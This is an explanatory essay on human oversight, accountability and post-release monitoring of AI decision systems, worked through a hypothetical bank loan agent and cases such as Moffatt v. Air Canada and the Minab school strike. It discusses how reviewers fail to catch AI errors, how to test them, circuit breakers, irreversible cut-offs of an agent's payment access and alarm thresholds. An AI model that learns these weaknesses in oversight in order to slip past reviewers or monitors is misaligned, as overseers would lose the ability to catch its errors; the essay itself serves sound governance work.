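Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The version that approves loans by itself could therefore comply, provided someone can watch it and stop it.

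Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator, according to the European Commission. IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart identifies the reviewer but doesn't show whether she has ten minutes for a difficult file, or what her manager thinks of officers who override the system.

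In memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President tells US federal agencies that operators should receive periodic training specific to the system. Each agency decides what oversight suits a high-impact use but must, where practicable, include a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

### The reviewers' working day

Reading 40,000 drafts a year at five minutes each takes about 3,333 hours. An officer works perhaps 220 days a year after holidays and training, so one officer would have to read about 182 drafts a day, which would take some 15 hours. The bank therefore needs two officers who do nothing else. At 40 seconds a draft, one officer could get through all 182 in about two hours.

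If 2% of the drafts are wrong, the two officers together see three or four wrong ones a day. An officer who signs everything without reading it is right 98% of the time, so neither she nor her manager will easily notice that she has stopped checking.

The earlier estimate of 200 remaining wrong refusals was based on officers catching three in four. If they catch 60%, they correct 480 of the 800 wrong drafts and let 320 through. If they also overturn 1% of the 39,200 correct drafts, they add 392 wrong decisions, so their 3,333 hours of work prevent a net 88 wrong decisions instead of 480. These rates are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a bank has to count bad overrides as well as good ones.

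### How people respond to wrong advice

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The first group includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green points out that, by the letter of such laws, even a nominal human role can be enough to avoid the restriction. The UK's data protection regulator says that rubber-stamping is not enough, and approving a decision in 40 seconds might well count as rubber-stamping.

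Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the tasks required of them. Second, because the policies rely on people to perform those tasks anyway, they give agencies a false sense of security about faulty systems and let the blame fall on the reviewer.

His evidence includes mistakes both in accepting a tool's output and in overriding it. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk assessment tools, frequently to detain people the tools had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. More encouragingly, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

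Controlled experiments show more clearly how much wrong advice can influence people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

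Loan officers might do better, because a payslip is easier to check than a mammogram. The gap also combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. On the other hand, nearly a third of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than loan officers would get from one wrong draft in 50.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases (143) and the cadets in 3.9% (20). The cadets' training may not explain this difference, because cadets also differ from the public in many other ways. The cadets did not seem any less reluctant than the public to take good advice.

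Small design choices can also affect whether reviewers correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. At the bank, an officer could let a mistake through if signing a draft takes one click but overriding it requires writing three paragraphs. A manager might have introduced that requirement to discourage careless overrides.

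These experiments mostly concern errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes them from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the system did not flag. The refusal of 3 March involved both. The officer accepted a wrong draft, and nothing on her screen showed that the applicant had uploaded a newer payslip.

Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, according to the literature that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the payslip line that gives the income would help an officer more than a fluent paragraph about "unstable income".

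### The regulators' doubts

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026). At a central banking conference the following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that keeping a person in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026).

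Much of the difficulty of human review is the volume of work to check. Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change* that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, and may now be growing faster. Longer tasks involve more steps that somebody would have to check. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes in its summary of the FSB report that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them.

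Financial firms had already told the Bank of England much the same at roundtables in late 2025 (Bank of England, 2026). Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems.

One large bank's fraud system suggests a way around the volume problem. The system builds on infrastructure that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it goes live. The Asian Banker reports that the system contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20% year on year. The figures do not show how many bad rules the analysts rejected. Still, a person can much more plausibly review a few rules carefully than millions of transactions.

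The loan bank could similarly have its credit committee approve every change to the prompt, the threshold or the lending rules. That might prevent a change that leads to hundreds of wrong refusals, though it would not catch an individual misread payslip.

The regulators support checking as well as accountability. An accountable executive has a good reason to pay for checks that would catch a system using an old payslip, but she will not notice the error herself. The FSB suggests human approval, or approval by two people, for agents' transactions above a certain value. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has also called for clear accountability together with "the right human oversight".

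Two officers can read all of the bank's drafts, so volume is also a weak objection to reviewing them. A more serious concern for this bank, given the experiments, is that the officers may read every draft and still miss the errors.

### When review can work

Defenders of human review can reply that it often fails because organisations set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases the system is known to get wrong. Finishing fewer files because they override the system should not hurt their careers. When they make a decision, they also need to see how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are. The FSB similarly asks for sufficient "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggests rewarding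 the quality of reviewers' decisions.

Time is the most expensive of these conditions, because allowing ten minutes a file would require four officers instead of two. The bank could instead have two officers spend 20 minutes on each of the riskiest 10,000 files and leave the other 30,000 unread. Suppose those 10,000 contained 80% of the wrong drafts, and officers with more time caught 90% of them. They would correct 576 errors a year, compared with 480 when they hurry through every file. But if the wrong drafts were spread evenly across all the files, they would correct only 180. The program that sorts the files may miss errors such as a misread income, so the bank should test how well it can pick out risky files before it stops reading the rest.

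Reviewers also need information beyond the system's summary. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a scenario in which a loan officer considers exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, and can pause the system if she detects systematic bias. An officer who sees only the summary has little chance of recognizing such circumstances or detecting bias.

The bank can also ask officers to open the applicant's documents and enter the monthly income before they see the AI's draft. *Trusting the Tool* lists committing to an answer before seeing the AI's among the measures that reduce over-reliance. On 3 March, an officer who looked at both payslips would have entered a figure €400 higher than the system's, and the software could have flagged the difference. The extra step takes time, and hurried officers may enter any number just to see the draft.

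Green doubts that such measures are enough. He notes that many officials already have the authority to override algorithms, and that most evidence suggests this does not improve outcomes. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before they start. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of public review and approval, but it can gather the evidence. Both Green and his critics have reason to want the bank to measure how often its own officers catch the system's errors when using its own screens at their normal working speed.

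### Testing the reviewers

The bank can test officers much as it tests software, with cases whose correct answer it already knows. It takes old applications, plants an error in each draft and mixes the drafts into the normal queue. Officers know about the planted drafts but not which ones they are, and the software holds back the resulting letters so that no applicant receives one. Planting only two drafts a day keeps errors rare, as they are in ordinary work, and gives the bank 100 cases over 50 days. If the officers catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%, so the bank can reject the earlier assumption of 75%.

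The planted errors should vary, because officers might spot nearly every missing debt but hardly any outdated payslips. The test should also include unusual but correct drafts, to find out how often officers wrongly overturn them.

A more informative version records the officer's judgement twice, before and after seeing the AI's draft. In the loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people first judge an application without help, from details such as income, loan amount and credit history. Testers can then calculate how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Suppose officers get 80 of the 100 planted cases right by themselves, then change 24 of those answers after seeing the draft. The wrong advice has overturned 30% of their correct judgements. In the other 20 cases the officers were wrong from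 the start, so they probably need training in lending more than a warning about AI.

The bank can compare screen designs in the same way. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) divided people making loan decisions into six groups. One had no AI, one saw a prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four also saw an explanation, such as similar applicants or changes that would have reversed the result. Each person decided only eight loans in the main session. A bank with two officers would need far more cases from each, probably over several months.

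Override rates take almost no effort to collect, since the log already records them, and they can show that review is working poorly. If officers override 0.5% of drafts, they change 200 a year. That means they catch at most a quarter of the 800 wrong drafts, even if every override is right. If they override 5%, or 2,000 drafts, at least 1,200 of those overrides must be mistakes. A rate near 2% proves little, because officers could be overriding 800 correct drafts and approving the 800 wrong ones. The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve everything, as well as patterns of overrides that point to a wider problem with the agent.

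Asking officers whether they trust the system is a poor substitute for any of this, because an officer can sincerely describe herself as sceptical and still sign 182 drafts in a morning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses the difference between trust, which people report, and reliance, which shows in what they do.

### Stopping the system

The AI Act's "safe state" has to be defined for each system. For the loan agent, it could mean that no new payment leaves the bank, every unfinished application waits in a queue with its status marked, and the log stays intact. Switching off the server might leave an applicant with a signed contract and no money. It would be better to withdraw the agent's access to the payment system, in a way the agent cannot reverse, and let it keep drafting decisions for officers. The FSB describes this kind of gradual return to human operation as an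 alternative to a complete shutdown.

The bank must also decide who may use the switch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which software transcribes job interviews and evaluates the applicants. The transcription is less accurate for some people, so their evaluations may be wrong. The person overseeing an individual interview can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. People with a systemic or compliance role can stop the evaluation software. This division makes sense because someone who sees one interview at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across hundreds. At the bank, an officer could reject a draft, and the head of consumer lending could suspend automatic approvals after seeing the overall figures.

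A person may still be too slow. The agent normally approves about 40 loans a business day. Suppose a fault makes it approve one every ten seconds. If a manager needs 20 minutes to notice and another ten to reach someone who can stop it, the agent will have approved 180 loans, worth up to €900,000. An automatic limit of 80 approvals a day would cap the loss at €400,000 even if nobody was watching. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the advisory group suggested predefined limits like this, called circuit breakers, for some higher-risk uses. Seers reports that the Bank is also considering circuit breakers or kill switches for trading across the whole market.

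Stopping a system can also cause harm. Some members of the same group worried that a kill switch that shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. The loan bank has a smaller but still awkward version of this problem, because people may be waiting for money to repair a car or pay a deposit.

Practice shutdowns show whether the arrangements for stopping a system work. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may test how it detects and contains a failure, suspends the system and recovers. The bank could trigger a false alarm on a normal working day and measure the time until the last payment goes out. It could then check that no applications were lost and that the officers know what to do next.

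The drill should last long enough to test the fallback as well. If the whole system is off and an officer needs 30 minutes to decide an application by hand, the 160 applications that arrive each day take 80 hours of work. The two reviewers can handle about 30 a day, so the backlog grows by about 130 a day and reaches about 650 within a working week. A manager who expects that backlog may hesitate to stop the system, so the bank needs to arrange extra staff, or a way to pause new applications, before an emergency.

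## Who answers for an AI system's decisions

The head of consumer lending can suspend automatic approvals and an officer can reject a draft, but those powers do not settle who must answer to the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused on 3 March. The officer signed the refusal, the provider's program had picked the older payslip, and the credit committee had set the threshold that the applicant missed by three points, so the officer, the provider and the committee can each truthfully say that the others contributed.

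Accountability has four elements: an identified person or body, a duty to explain, a forum that can judge the explanation (such as a court, a regulator or a board) and a consequence if the forum finds fault. Suppose a bank's AI program rejects a loan applicant. If the bank identifies nobody as responsible, its call centre can pass the applicant from one department to another until she gives up. If it names the head of consumer lending but imposes no duty to explain, the head can simply reply that the score was too low. If the head explains the decision only to the lending team, nobody independent tests the explanation. If an ombudsman sides with the applicant but the bank can ignore the ruling, the applicant is no better off and the bank has little reason to fix the program.

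### Owners and approval stages

Most guidance starts with naming a responsible person. In the opinion piece *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan, an executive at Ireland's investment agency, recommends linking each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and the evidence behind its approval. NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations also document the authority they have delegated to each role. A data scientist who needs three signatures to switch off automatic loan approvals is the wrong owner for a hazard that someone must stop within minutes, even if she understands the system better than the head of consumer lending does.

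Accountability gaps tend to arise between departments. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) observes that in financial firms one group is usually responsible for the quality of AI models and another for the continuity of services, and that the two rarely share a register. The first group might approve the loan system without asking what happens if the provider withdraws it, and the second might not know that the system exists. Houlihan points to another gap. AI features often arrive in software a company already uses, and because nobody buys them separately, nobody assesses them unless reassessment is part of someone's job.

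An owner with a lending target may approve her own project too easily, so many organisations require approval at fixed stages from people outside it. For the loan system, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence required | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Impact assessment, requirements table and contract terms | Head of procurement |
| Shadow run | Access limits, and proof that the system cannot affect real decisions | Head of information security |
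| Launch of the drafting version | Error rates below the agreed limits, and the officers' measured catch rate | Chief risk officer |
| Automatic approvals | Attack tests, a daily limit and a successful practice shutdown | Credit committee, with one named signatory |

By the third stage the bank has paid the provider, trained its officers and perhaps announced a date, so the chief risk officer is under much more pressure to approve than the head of procurement was. A pass mark set at the start makes it easier to refuse. Requiring a named signatory also helps, because members of a large committee may each assume that someone else has read the file.

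Memorandum M-25-21 requires each US federal agency to have a chief AI officer. This officer grants the waivers described earlier and is also supposed to promote the agency's use of AI. Combining the two jobs gives one senior person enough authority to get problems fixed, but it also lets the official responsible for faster adoption waive the safeguards that slow it down.

### The three lines

Banks commonly divide risk management among "three lines". The first line is the people who run the system and are responsible for its risks, here the head of consumer lending and her staff. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set standards and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board's audit committee.

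After the refusal of 3 March, the first line would correct the decision and look for similar cases. The second line might ask why the bank's tests had included no applicants with two payslips. Internal audit might then ask why the second line had approved a test plan with that gap.

People in the later lines usually know less about the system, and an auditor who can't interpret a prompt log may end up checking meeting minutes instead. The lines may also be less separate than they look, because if all three rely on the provider's test report, the bank has in effect checked the system only once.

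### An internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing an AI system from inside the company that builds it. It borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance, and has five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles the company has promised to follow. They look at similar systems elsewhere, review the ethics of the use and assess its social impact, but hardly touch the system itself.
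2. In mapping, they record who built which part and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways each part could fail and the results, and rank the failures for testing.
3. In artifact collection, they use a checklist to gather the documents that should exist, such as model cards and descriptions of the datasets. If some are missing, the auditors may make the product team write them.
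4. In testing, they try to provoke the failures on the list. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, according to its likelihood and severity.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the promises from the first stage. With the engineers, they write a plan to reduce the risks, and they file the records in a design history from which a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions.

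The interviews could reveal problems that don't appear in the documents. Suppose the provider's engineers assume that the bank removes outdated payslips, while the bank's staff assume that the system always picks the newest one. Each assumption is reasonable by itself, and neither team would think to write it down. An auditor who talked to both teams could find the conflict before the system refused anyone.

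Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented projects. For a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, the audit leads to more varied training data and to turning the automatic trigger off by default. For a tool that screens reports of child abuse, the audit might end with the company cancelling the project. Allowing for this outcome is useful because an audit that can never lead to cancellation is a weak control.

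The procedure does not specify how much inequality between groups is acceptable or which systems need an audit. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that audits can become a way to manage its reputation. A bank that buys its system needs a contract that gives it access to the provider's staff and files, because the mapping and collection stages depend on them.

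Hiring outside auditors reduces the conflict of interest, but a claim that a product has been audited guarantees little. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) find in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that AI audits remain poorly defined and that outsiders cannot easily verify such claims. A bank that receives one should at least ask what the auditors tested and who paid them.

### Duties attached to named managers

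UK financial regulators have declined to write rules specific to AI, according to Shelby, and rely partly on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under this regime, a bank generally needs a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her personally, but it must prove that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to take.

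Executives can be held personally responsible for how their firm oversees technology it buys. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and many of them then had trouble reaching their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB properly supervised the company doing the work. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

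The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts a provider's assurances about a loan system takes a similar risk. The regime covers the first and last elements of accountability well, because it names a person in advance and she can lose money or her career. Its weakness is that the "reasonable steps" standard may reward managers for collecting paperwork. An executive with a file of vendor reports might escape a penalty even if none of the reports covered tests on the bank's own applicants.

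### When a buyer becomes the provider

Between companies, the EU AI Act assigns duties according to what each one does. For faults in the loan system, the division would be roughly as follows once the high-risk duties start in December 2027:

| Fault | Who answers under the Act |
|---|---|
| The program picks the older of two payslips | The provider, which must design an accurate system and correct its faults |
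| The bank's website marks old payslips as new | The bank, to the extent that it controls the input data |
| Officers have only 40 seconds for each draft | The bank, which must support its reviewers |
| Another company updates the language model, which starts to misread scans | The provider, which remains responsible for the product as a whole |

The 3 March fault fits the first and third rows, so a regulator could pursue both companies. In the fourth case, the provider needs information from the model's developer. The Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, except for some free and open-source components.

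Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties in three cases. The first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can then divide the duties differently. The second is when it substantially modifies a high-risk system by making a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The third is when it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, as in the earlier example of the general chatbot.

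If the provider sells the version that approves loans by itself, it remains the provider. If the bank's own engineers instead connect the drafting version to the payment system, the bank would probably become the provider and would need a technical file for a product it did not build. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A company that sells credit-scoring software can hardly have done so.

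The rule stops a buyer from making a product more dangerous and leaving the seller to answer for it. It may also discourage improvements. A bank that could retrain the model to read immigrants' documents better might leave the flaw alone and wait for an update, for fear of becoming the provider.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

A bank's contract with its provider can require the provider to share information, help with complaints, keep old model versions and refund losses. It cannot transfer the bank's legal duties, so a regulator can fine the bank for poor oversight whatever the provider promised. It also cannot take away the rights of an applicant who never signed it. Colorado's new law voids some indemnities even between the companies themselves.

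Even a valid indemnity may cover little. Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. For example, if the bank pays €200,000 a year and a malfunctioning agent pays out €900,000 in bad loans, the bank can recover at most €200,000 under the contract. The bank can try to negotiate a higher limit, but a small provider might go bankrupt before it could pay.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

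Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, because people can hardly challenge a system they don't know about.

Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most listed high-risk systems, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

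To explain the refusal of 3 March usefully, the bank would tell the applicant that an AI system scored her application 57 against a threshold of 60, took her income from last year's payslip and drafted the refusal that an officer signed. She could then see the mistake immediately. If the bank wrote only that "the model considered many factors", she would have nothing to check. The bank can give the useful explanation only if it logged the payslip and the threshold.

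Article 86 gives her no right to a new decision, so she has to seek one under other laws. EU data protection law lets people contest significant decisions that are fully automated, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers ask a person at the lender to explain and review an automated credit assessment. In the United States, Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal but not to a review.

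An appeal helps only if the reviewer can reach a different result. If a bank sends a complaint back to the officer who signed the refusal, and she reviews the same payslip, she will probably refuse again.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for an automated answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over about 650 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, after their grandmother died. The chatbot said that a passenger could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

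Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

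The case gives companies only limited guidance. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions do not bind other courts. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but lost that point because it never produced them, so the case leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would work. The airline also did not describe what kind of chatbot it used.

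Air Canada also offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight when setting the amount. A court might similarly believe an applicant if a bank can't produce its records.

All four elements of accountability were present, but only for one determined passenger. If 20 of the bank's 200 wrongly refused applicants complain each year and receive €300 each, the bank pays €6,000. Another loan officer might cost €60,000, so the bank saves money by leaving the errors alone. If a regulator made the bank find and compensate all 200 applicants, it would pay €60,000, as much as it would cost to hire the officer and prevent the errors.

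### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Thorough testing is therefore not a defence in itself, though it might have been for Air Canada.

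The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for faults introduced by their own updates, and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Contracts cannot exclude these claims.

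However, the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. If the bank's app deleted an applicant's family photos, she might have a claim against its manufacturer. But if the loan system wrongly refused her, her loss would be purely financial, like Moffatt's, and the directive would not help. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Refused applicants must still rely mainly on discrimination, data protection and national law.

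### Blaming the nearest person

When an AI system fails, the person closest to the failure is the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators with limited control over an automated system often absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology rather than the person using it.

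One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. They had no direct indicator of the water level, and nothing in the control room showed that maintenance workers had left a valve closed two days earlier. Newspapers still blamed human error. After an Air France flight crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American coverage also focused on the pilots. The autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, a fault that Airbus already knew about and had begun to fix on other aircraft.

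A third case, still open when Elish wrote, began in 2018 when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Critics can reply that operators sometimes deserve blame. Investigators found that the Uber driver had been watching her phone, and a rule that always blamed the system would give drivers less reason to watch the road. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. She also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the plaintiffs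 blamed the manufacturer, probably because the publicity came after months of investigation.

Her evidence comes from a few prominent accidents and concerns public perceptions more than legal liability, so it doesn't show how often operators take unfair blame. The law can instead place responsibility above the operator. The senior managers regime holds senior managers accountable, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline liable without blaming any employee.

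I think Elish's argument is most useful before someone becomes the designated reviewer, as a way to judge whether holding her responsible would be fair, given what she could know and what she could change. The loan officer could have opened the second payslip, so she bears some responsibility. But if her manager gave her 182 drafts a day and measured her speed, disciplining her would leave the next officer with the same 40 seconds.

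### The strike on a school in Minab

The hardest recent case is a missile strike that hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November), reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123. Media reports cite US officials confirming US involvement. The Pentagon had opened an investigation by March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but O'Connor reports that it had not released the findings by 26 November.

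US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the airstrikes on Iran with the help of Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Maven runs Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school. He added that the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Claude may not have been the only model involved. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that, according to a government legal brief, Maven also uses Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

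Nobody has established publicly that either model contributed to the strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays officials' accounts, first reported by Bloomberg, of the unreleased investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Some analysts had noticed the new walls, separate entrances and playground, but the main targeting database still listed a military site. If these accounts are right, the central error was in the data before any AI system used it.

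Sources disagree on how much the AI contributed to that error. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) blames the software in its headline, but its summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. According to Outlook India, the investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

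This last account is close to Elish's worry. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. A person who approves a strike in that time, using a record that wrongly lists a military site, makes the final decision but has little chance of catching the error. Amodei's answer therefore identifies someone to hold responsible without showing that this person had real control.

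Amodei may well be right that he does not know, since a supplier often cannot see how a customer uses its model, especially on classified systems. The US military must still answer for the strike, and its own investigation is so far the only known forum with full access to the evidence. But unless Anthropic can find out whether Claude helped to select or check the target, it cannot correct a possible fault or judge whether human review worked as Anthropic assumes in its policy. It could ask for a contractual right to that information after a serious incident, though a military customer might refuse.

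Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, puts more of the responsibility on the buyer. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

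## Monitoring, changes and incidents after release

The head of consumer lending can answer for the loan system only if she knows how well it works now. Her test results describe the system version, applicants and staff at launch, and all three change. The bank might start advertising to students, whose pay comes from several part-time jobs. The provider might update the model. Officers who opened every payslip in the first month may open one in five by the sixth because they have found so few mistakes.

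Shelby calls the result silent degradation. A crash is obvious, but a system that gets worse keeps answering on time and in the usual format. In Shelby's example, a firm moves into a new group of customers and its credit model slowly becomes miscalibrated, meaning that its estimates of default no longer match actual defaults, while every measure of availability remains normal.

### Who has to monitor

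Article 72 of the EU AI Act puts the wider monitoring duty on the provider. According to Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still complies. Some of that data may come from deployers such as banks, and the provider needs it because it cannot see which borrowers repaid. Each bank sees only its own problems, so only the provider can notice a pattern such as two odd refusals at each of ten banks.

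Under Article 26, the bank must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. According to the European Commission page on the article, a financial institution fulfils this monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. A bank therefore doesn't need a separate monitoring routine for the AI Act. Whether the bank notices silent degradation in the system depends on how it applies rules that cover all its operations.

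Memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to monitor the performance and possible harms of high-impact AI for as long as they use it. Neither the memorandum nor the two articles set a sample size or an error rate at which someone must act.

### An alarm rule

Suppose officers recheck 200 of the system's drafts each week, chosen at random. Normally 2% of drafts are wrong, so they expect four errors. Some weeks will bring six or seven by bad luck, and the bank has to pick a number at which luck stops being a good explanation. If errors occur independently, the chance of nine or more is

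P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 8,

which comes to about 0.02. An alarm at nine errors would therefore sound falsely in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the same formula gives a 0.41 chance of an alarm each week, so the bank waits about two and a half weeks for one on average. At 800 applications a week, the doubling adds 16 wrong drafts a week, or about 40 before the alarm sounds. About one time in eight, the alarm will still be silent after four weeks.

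A larger sample shortens the wait. The hours below assume ten minutes a draft:

| Drafts rechecked a week | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling each week | Average wait | Officers' time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 errors | 2.0% of weeks | 41% | 2.5 weeks | 33 hours |
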